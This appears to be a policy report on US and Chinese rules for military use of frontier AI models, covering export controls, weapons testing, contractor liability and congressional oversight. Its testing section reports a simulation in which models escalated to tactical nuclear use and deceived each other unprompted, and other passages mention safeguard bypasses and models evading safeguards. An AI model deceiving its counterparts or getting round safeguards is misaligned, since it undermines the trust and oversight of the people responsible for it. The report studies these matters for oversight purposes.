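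Developers also have to monitor whom their engineers help at military headquarters. An OpenAI engineer who helps American troops use a targeting system is not providing a defence service, because the troops are not foreign. Helping an allied officer there with the same system could count as a defence service.

### Published work and fundamental research

Both systems exclude information that is already public and the results of fundamental research, in line with NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open science. Most of what universities publish under DARPA's AI Forge programme should therefore be free of export controls. But the exclusion does not extend to everything used in the research. A foreign doctoral student could read the finished paper and still need a licence to handle a controlled model that the team used.

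Publishing a model's weights has a more lasting effect because developers then lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government might want to require a licence before publication, but it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. If they do, a licence requirement would be much harder to defend in court.

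### Australia and Britain

AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, has made some of these exports easier. Since September 2024, section 126.7 of ITAR has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many defence articles, technical data and defence services without a licence for each transfer. Technologies on an exclusion list still need licences. The US Department of Commerce relaxed its licence requirements for exports to Australia and Britain in April 2024.

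The developer in the example might therefore be able to supply the aiming system to an approved British contractor without a licence, but not to a French one. The exemption would probably not cover a British engineer on a work visa in California, because it depends on whether an organisation is approved, not on a person's nationality.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is best known for requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide, but it also created an export control category, 4E091, for model weights. The category covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations and would have applied to both civilian and military models.

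Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The administration said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The rule's text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until an interim final rule removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce confirms in the text of the interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

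The November rule took effect at once, although Commerce is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It controls computing power instead of model weights. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. Commerce's reason is that such access could help train models for military and intelligence work.

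No entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers model weights now that category 4E091 has gone. Weights are probably still "technology" under the EAR, so the general restrictions on countries, buyers and uses can apply to them. For example, a developer would still need a licence to send weights to a Chinese military intelligence agency.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

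For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department treated access to two commercial models as an export. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter applied to access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

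The government was worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking capabilities. These reportedly included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and open process for doing so.

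On 26 June the US Commerce Department allowed certain American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis for the letter was weak. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Fable users send questions and get answers without receiving the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

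Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. Professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead treating individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That argument seems stronger for controlling an answer about missile guidance than for banning a whole model.

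A customer of Anthropic sued over the letter on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later defended the letter before a House committee, saying it resulted from the government's own assessment of the risks. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global (2026)). A developer with foreign staff on a defence project therefore has to plan for the possibility of another letter, even though the list entry for weights no longer exists.

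### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026 in a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26.

Some of the bans in China's draft concern defence directly. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, companies could not export the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence or of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". A Chinese developer that tuned a model on such data could not sell the core technology abroad at all, whereas a similar American developer could at least apply for a licence. The draft is also clearer about tuning than the American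 rules, because it makes training data a reason for control. Much would still depend on how officials interpreted "core technology" and "sensitive".

China's draft export controls would treat remote access more leniently than Commerce did in June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers putting a restricted model on computers overseas but not access through a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Officials described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

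The catalogue was still a draft at the end of October, and no final version appears to have taken effect by early December. But companies have had to register certain transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

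## Who must test the systems, and who bears the cost if they fail?

The Department's testing rules, like the export rules, are strictest for weapons and much looser for software that advises the people who fire them. Most frontier models in military service are used in this advisory role. Developers have few legal duties to test their models for military use, apart from any they accept in a contract.

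### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the Department first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. Once someone switches on a fully autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. An operator can watch and stop a supervised weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive bans none of these. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That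 would be stricter than the written directive, which defines a class of weapons that need nobody in the loop.

The Department must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for input. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

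Three senior officials must also approve some weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the CDAO, takes part only in the first decision. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. defence policy act for fiscal 2026, requires the Department to tell the congressional defence committees about a waiver within 30 days and explain it.

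It is unclear how often anyone has used this process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the Department was still largely unwilling to discuss how it applied the directive to particular weapons.

The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes cyber operations. It probably doesn't cover a language model that reads intelligence reports and proposes 50 targets, because an officer still chooses what to attack. The House Armed Services Committee seems to read it this way, since its bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links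 detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is good if officers have only seconds to check each proposal. The difficulty would be deciding what other software to include, because senior officials could hardly review every mapping or scheduling program that a headquarters uses.

President Trump gave the Department 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) had written to ask how the Department would prevent friendly fire, including accidents that begin with a bad targeting recommendation, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he wanted Congress to write the human role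 into law.

### Which other rules survive

| Rule | What it requires or required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with senior approval for some | In force, with an update due since September |
| The Department's AI ethical principles, 2020 | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | Apparently in force |
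| National security memorandum and framework, October 2024 | A ban on some uses, and risk assessments and testing for others | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| White House budget office rules, April 2025 | Testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI | In force, but national security systems are exempt |

Directive 3000.09 gives the ethical principles some force by requiring AI in weapons to be consistent with them, but they are too general to work as a test. For example, "governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, but the principles set no limit on how long that may take.

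The 2024 framework was more specific. For example, it barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026, arguing that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". It ordered a replacement policy within 90 days that would follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". It also gave the Department and the director of national intelligence until early October to submit standard testing methods, which officials would publish only "where appropriate". Some of the new rules may therefore already exist unpublished, and a classified annex will stay secret.

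Commentators disagree about the direction of these changes. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), instead saw the memorandum and an executive order on AI security as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both have a point, because the administration withdrew rules on how agencies use AI while asking for more testing and tighter control over suppliers.

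The 2025 rules exempt national security systems, which include weapons, intelligence work and military command, but not routine administration. Oddly, a model that screens job applicants for an Army hospital may therefore face a stricter public testing rule than one that proposes targets.

### The cut to the testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed forces to judge their own purchases. The armed services still run their own tests, and the office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found duplicated work and tasks that the law did not require, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million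 a year.

In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the cut signalled faster adoption without the checks that had existed since the 1980s. Toh and Ayoub add that the Department has sharply reduced its work on civilian harm, and they question whether it can get enough data from companies to examine proprietary systems properly.

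The cut probably matters more for drones and missiles than for chatbots, because the office concentrates on large weapons programmes and might never have reviewed a model that the Department rents as a service. But if the Department builds such a model into a major weapon, fewer independent staff will be available to question the test results.

It is also unclear whether anyone in government tested the four developers' models before the CDAO made its 2025 awards. Asked about this, a defence official said the Department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work, and declined to elaborate. That is a fair answer for an experiment, since a prototype is meant to show whether something works. Khlaaf replied that experiments also carry risks. If the Department trains a model on military data, for example, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying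 the model's answers.

Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Department's AI centre, supported experiments but wanted much more testing before operational use. He thought the government should study the companies' own results and run its own tests. He said the model weights would be "a big deal" for those tests. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time to repeat a long trial. A model's behaviour can also change a great deal without any change to its weights. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler after the company altered its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question.

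### What the developers promise

All four developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers to test for and the precautions to take if a model crosses a threshold. The main dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Tests under these frameworks may show that a model could help a terrorist, but not how often it mistakes a school for a barracks.

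The frameworks apply to models rather than customers, so the general model underneath a military version should normally have gone through the developer's tests. Developers report many of the results in the system cards that accompany major releases, but none of the four appears to have published a card for a version made only for the military. This gap matters when the military version behaves differently. For instance, a public card may report how often Claude refuses dangerous requests, but that figure would not apply to a version that refuses less.

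When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. It later told DefenseScoop that it carries out "rigorous safety testing", and cited an international certificate for AI management and good scores on public rankings for resistance to manipulation. It gave no details of any tests done with or for the Department.

OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the same questions. OpenAI has since given assurances about safeguards for classified work. Its published terms include the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before AI goes into autonomous weapons, but do not specify whether OpenAI or the Department must do it. It is not publicly known whether anyone must retest Google's model if the company adjusts its filters for the government. xAI has said the least about how it tests what it sells to the military.

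A developer also lacks the knowledge to do some of this testing well. It does not know the rules of engagement, the state of the military's maps or how analysts work when they are tired. The Department knows these things but may not understand why the model fails. The 2025 agreements at least provide for the two sides to exchange test data, and under them developers also help with risk forecasting.

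### Government evaluators and the secret framework

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the main civilian body that evaluates frontier models for the government. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release.

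The October 2024 memorandum divided the evaluations by whether they were classified. The centre led unclassified tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to run classified tests on cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to run classified tests on nuclear weapons. President Trump's June memorandum removed the legal basis for this arrangement, but cooperation can continue by agreement, and the NSA's director now has a leading role in writing the standard methods for national security systems.

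These evaluations mostly test whether a model would be dangerous if misused. A model could pass every test for nuclear secrets and still not be good enough for a particular military task, such as interpreting satellite photographs.

The centre's independence is in some doubt. In November, the Associated Press report *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) described a recent request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House can coordinate several agencies more easily than a small technical body can. But it is urging the Department to adopt frontier models quickly, so it has a reason to prefer results that do not cause delay.

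At the start of August 2026, the White House invited AI companies to review a draft safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The voluntary framework covers the testing of frontier models. The White House finalised it that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

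Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies proposed ideas that would keep federal contracts coming. A coalition from left and right wanted the text of the AI review framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, so the biggest companies could prepare for rules that their smaller competitors had not read.

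There may be good reasons to keep particular test questions secret, but they are weaker for the framework itself. Without its text, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers versions made for the military, or what happens to a model that fails. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also asked the two companies to hold models back from British government testers until it was sure that American systems were secure. Holding them back would delay one of the few outside checks.

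### Tests on military tasks

Researchers without access to classified systems have tested ordinary commercial models on military problems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

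Payne ran 21 games. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. They also tried to deceive each other without being told to.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used a simpler design in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as escalation, intervention and alliances, and compared their recommendations. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven varied their advice by country, often recommending more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China or Russia.

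The second result may be more useful to a military buyer. A planner who knows that a model tends to recommend force can allow for it, but a tendency that varies with the country named in the question is easy to miss. The result also shows that two products that seem interchangeable in a contract may give different advice in the same crisis.

Other tests measure knowledge. EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military, reported in October 2025 that its small model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of its tests of combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The company wrote the tests and sells the model, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison. Even so, the result suggests that a small model trained on military material can compete with a much larger one on narrow questions.

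None of these tests shows how a model would behave in military service. Payne's models played heads of state, whereas the Department says people make its critical decisions. A model may treat a written crisis as a game and choose moves that make a dramatic story. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a behaviour would occur outside the games, and no group of human leaders played the same games for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and the versions on classified networks may have different prompts and safeguards.

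The simulations do give a reason to test for escalation before anyone uses a model to suggest military options. A better test of a targeting system would include its users. Officers could work under time pressure through old cases, some of which had out-of-date records or a hospital marked in the wrong place, while testers counted how many of the system's mistakes the officers caught. Toh and Ayoub warn that people may defer too readily to a machine's recommendation, which a test of the model alone would not detect.

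### Who would answer for a wrong target

The American forces that struck an Iranian girls' school early in the war were reportedly using out-of-date data that labelled it a military facility, according to NOTUS. It is not publicly known whether a model helped select the target. Suppose a frontier model inside an integrator's system had proposed the school from an old record, and an officer had approved the strike.

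The Department says responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The White House likewise holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. This keeps the duty with people who can refuse an order or face a court martial. However, under the law of war, commanders are judged on the information they reasonably had at the time. An officer who trusted a system approved by the Department and had no sign of an error might have committed no offence.

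The children's families would have little chance of compensation from an American court. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits some lawsuits against the government, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. The government can make voluntary payments.

Suing the companies would also be difficult. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims because they arose from combat. The case resembles the school example because in both, military personnel act on what a company's system displays. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection from lawsuits extends to contractors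 that depart from their military instructions.

Friendly fire would raise a different problem. American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service, but they or their families can try to sue a manufacturer. The manufacturer may then rely on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash because he could not get out through an escape hatch that opened outwards. The court held, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

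- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A frontier developer would struggle to meet the first condition. The court reasoned that if an official ordered standard helicopters by model number, the government would have no significant interest in how the hatch opened. A commercial language model is similar, because the Department buys it without choosing its design. The defence would be stronger if the Department specified the tuning data, the filters and the acceptable error rate.

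This gives developers a reason to let the government make the decisions. OpenAI controls its own safeguards, so it would find it harder to claim that the Department chose them. Google could point to any filter it changed at the government's request. The condition about warnings has a better effect, because a developer improves its position in court by telling the Department in writing about known faults. The second condition is hard to apply to a model whose answers vary, unless the contract sets a measurable standard, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed test.

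An integrator might have a better legal defence than the developer because it builds its system to military requirements. The integrator would probably blame the model, and the developer would blame the old record or the way the integrator connected the parts. The agreement between them may decide which of them pays, but companies rarely publish such agreements. Finding the cause would also require the system's logs, which are likely to be classified.

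Companies can instead try to settle in advance who bears the cost through an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. AI developers commonly offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims, but this would not cover harm from an air strike. The government usually cannot promise to cover unlimited losses, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not provided. Public Law 85-804, from 1958, allows an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks in defence contracts. It is not publicly known whether any frontier developer has requested or received this protection.

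Supporters of shielding contractors from liability argue that the military decides how to use their products, and that companies facing unlimited claims would charge much more or refuse the work. But shielding also weakens the incentive to test. A developer that owes no damages when its model contributes to a strike on the wrong target still risks its reputation and its next contract, but only if people learn that its model was involved. In the *Vincennes* case, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, eight years after their deaths and without admitting legal liability.

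## What can Congress and outside bodies see and change?

Courts offer little help to people harmed by a military mistake, so the public depends mainly on Congress and official investigators to learn whether a model was involved. Congress can also change the rules. If a developer has accepted an "any lawful use" clause, a new law against a particular use limits the Department immediately, without a contract renegotiation.

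### The ordinary checks

Congress passes two main defence laws each year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises spending, and an appropriations act provides the money. Either can forbid spending on a particular activity. These laws work well for overseeing an aircraft carrier, which has its own budget line. Frontier AI is harder to follow because the Department started its four 2025 awards with small sums of research money, none large enough to require advance notice to Congress.

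Congressional committees can also ask for classified briefings. Members learn more than the public but cannot repeat it, and officials largely choose what to tell them unless a committee already knows what to ask. A committee can subpoena documents but a single senator cannot, so Hegseth had no legal duty to answer Senator Warren's July request for the text of the eight classified network agreements.

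The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. In 2025 it reported that the Department's contracting data did not reliably show which OT prototypes had gone into production. Congress therefore cannot easily tell how often companies have won production awards without a new competition. The GAO has a right to inspect a company's records under an OT agreement, with exceptions. It generally does not hear losing bidders' protests about OT awards, whereas its published decisions on protests about standard contracts often reveal how officials chose the winner.

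The Department's inspector general can examine classified work and investigate complaints from staff and contractors. An OT agreement may leave less to audit, since the developer does not have to keep the cost records that many standard contracts require. The defence secretary can cite national security to stop an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans, though Congress must be told. The president can remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

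Journalists have even less access, and Biddle needed a freedom of information lawsuit to get redacted copies of the 2025 agreements.

### What the 2026 act requires

According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the authorisation act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many are meant to speed up the use of AI. The table shows those most relevant to frontier developers and also draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

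| Section | What the Department must do | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a security policy for its AI systems and review current practice | Review due 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Set security standards for AI contractors | Progress report due 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess its major systems | Method due 1 June 2027, assessments due 1 January 2028 |
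| 1535 | Set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI | Report due 31 January 2027 |

Congress has mostly required the Department to write policies and report on them. Section 1533 requires performance standards and testing procedures, but lets the Department decide how well a model must perform. The first compulsory assessments are due two years after the act became law, while Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release. The CDAO ordered the prototypes and also helps to assess them, because its head leads the assessment team.

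The compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those still in research or testing. The chatbots on GenAI.mil would qualify, but a model that helps 200 analysts propose targets might not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The Department was supposed to set it up by 1 April 2026. By the end of June, there was no public evidence of whether it had done so, although the act did not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee, and interest from even one senator may make busy officials less likely to neglect it.

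Section 1513 requires the Department to weigh the benefits of better security against how much it would slow AI development. Hegseth's January memorandum describes moving too slowly as the greater danger, which suggests he would favour speed. The section 1512 review must identify security gaps and recommend any new powers the Department needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

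### The 2027 bills

Congress had apparently not agreed on a final defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats opposed it because of the Iran war. House leaders had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill.

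The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its own version, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full Senate in June. A vote to bring it to the floor failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, wrote in September that negotiators might have to work from the committee's text.

In mid-November, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging members, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, to keep out of the bill export controls that he thought would harm American chip makers. The separate spending bill was also unfinished, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had only a draft on 15 November. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

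The House version would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which would have to include a way to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. The Senate committee's version would write the existing review process into law and add detailed conditions. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. An investigator could use these records after a strike on the wrong building. The committee would also create a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

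The Senate text would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban using AI to "monitor, track, profile or target" people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang considers the text's protections against surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

Much of this language comes from a bill that Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June 2026. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language in a draft that also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Evidently, some supporters of rapid adoption do not see legal limits as an obstacle.

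The Senate version would strengthen OpenAI's agreement without amending it, because the agreement's weapons clause depends on outside rules and Hegseth could not rewrite a statute the way he can rewrite Department policy. But the committee's text does not mention the deputy secretary's power to waive the weapons review, so it is unclear whether that power would survive.

Both versions would also make government purpose rights the default in defence contracts, although the Senate would apply the rule more narrowly, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). If the final text covered commercial AI, a developer might have to let the Department share its software with a competitor for government work.

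### The October 2026 bill on frontier contractors

Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main terms. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would then have to give the Department:

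- information about their security practices and who has access to model weights
- reports of unauthorised access, theft or sabotage, and of models that have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting
- notice of a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it
- notice of a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it is serious
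- confirmation, at least every 90 days, that their information is still accurate and complete

The bill pairs these compulsory reports with voluntary security guidance. That guidance might resemble a similar proposal from Representative Jackson, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would recommend ways to vet staff, control access and detect insider threats but would not require companies to adopt any of them.

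The four 2025 awards would qualify under the $100 million threshold if officials count their ceilings, but they might not if officials count only committed money.

Banks says the Pentagon needs this information to stop spies and protect the country's lead in AI, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reports could serve both aims because the Department would learn about faults that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. Developers and the public would not learn from them how the Department uses a model. A developer might hesitate to describe worrying behaviour to a customer that has already excluded one supplier as a security risk.

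Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It sets no minimum contract value and would add a reporting clause to both new and existing agreements. Developers would report to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Department would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days. Notifying Congress matters because the under secretary also oversees the office buying the models and may not welcome a report that delays them.

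### Limits in law and standard clauses

Statutory limits would take some decisions about control away from both the developer and the Department. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed such limits in March, soon after the Anthropic dispute. Her bill, described in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), would prohibit using the Department's AI for domestic mass surveillance and would restrict autonomous lethal weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for similar limits in the 2027 act.

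Gillibrand's June bill would go further on weapons. It would allow a few categories, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a mass attack. For anything else, Congress would have to pass a resolution naming the weapon, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* describes a dispute over whether the bill would "prohibit" military AI. It would not prohibit most uses, because it asks only for testing, legal review and a senior official's approval. But Congress might never approve some autonomous weapons, even if they were safer than the weapons they replaced.

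Another objection is that legal language may be too vague to enforce. Paul Lushenko, who studies drone warfare, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "human oversight" is difficult to define, partly because some people argue that designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon. Precise rules, however, may become outdated as technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest making detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review them. Expiry dates are sensible for rules on testing methods, but a ban on mass surveillance should not need renewing each time models improve.

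Standard contract clauses could be quicker to introduce and would stop each developer from negotiating separately. They could change control or safety duties, depending on their content. One proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require contractors to give the CDAO a "bill of materials" for their AI before an award and to be able to supply an updated version within 48 hours.

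The companies usually object to the cost, which would fall hardest on small suppliers. The bill of materials requirement also wouldn't normally reach OT agreements, because it would work through the Department's contracting regulations, which generally don't cover them. Gillibrand's bill avoids this gap by covering any "other agreement" for AI as well as contracts.

### Opening up the records

Security clearances would let an independent reviewer see secret work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has called for independent assessors, and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a proposal in Congress for a new review body. To settle disputes over military use, a reviewer would need both the Department's logs and the developer's test results.

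The Department could object that every extra person with access makes a leak more likely, and that a reviewer might second-guess commanders. Reviewing only finished operations would reduce the second-guessing. A harder problem is that the government grants clearances and can withdraw them, so the reviewer would need legal protection to be independent.

A House subcommittee draft would create protected channels for service members, employees and contractors to report AI failures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm article. A cleared OpenAI engineer might then be able to report a dangerous fault with less fear of retaliation. It is less clear whether the channels would cover a model that worked correctly but helped an office break the developer's usage limits.

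Publishing the agreements' terms, which Warren has asked to see, would be a simpler way to reduce secrecy. Companies have legitimate reasons to hide prices and technical methods, and the Department has reasons to hide which units use a model, but these reasons apply only weakly to a clause on domestic surveillance. The parties could publish the permitted uses, the developer's power over its safeguards and the procedure for disputes, and keep the rest confidential. An enemy might learn something from a published limit on weapons, but OpenAI has already published extracts from its own agreement.

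### Public testing and government models

A stronger public testing centre would take over some responsibility for safety from developers and the offices that buy their models. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged the administration to require independent testing and federal safety standards, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The Commerce Department's existing centre could do this work if Congress gave it money and legal authority.

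The administration opposes more compulsory checks, arguing that earlier rules delayed adoption. A civilian centre would also lack the classified data needed to test models on many military tasks. It could still test the general model once on behalf of all agencies, leaving military testers to concentrate on targeting or intelligence work. This would save time if the Department accepted the results, but the centre would have to work quickly to keep up with new releases.

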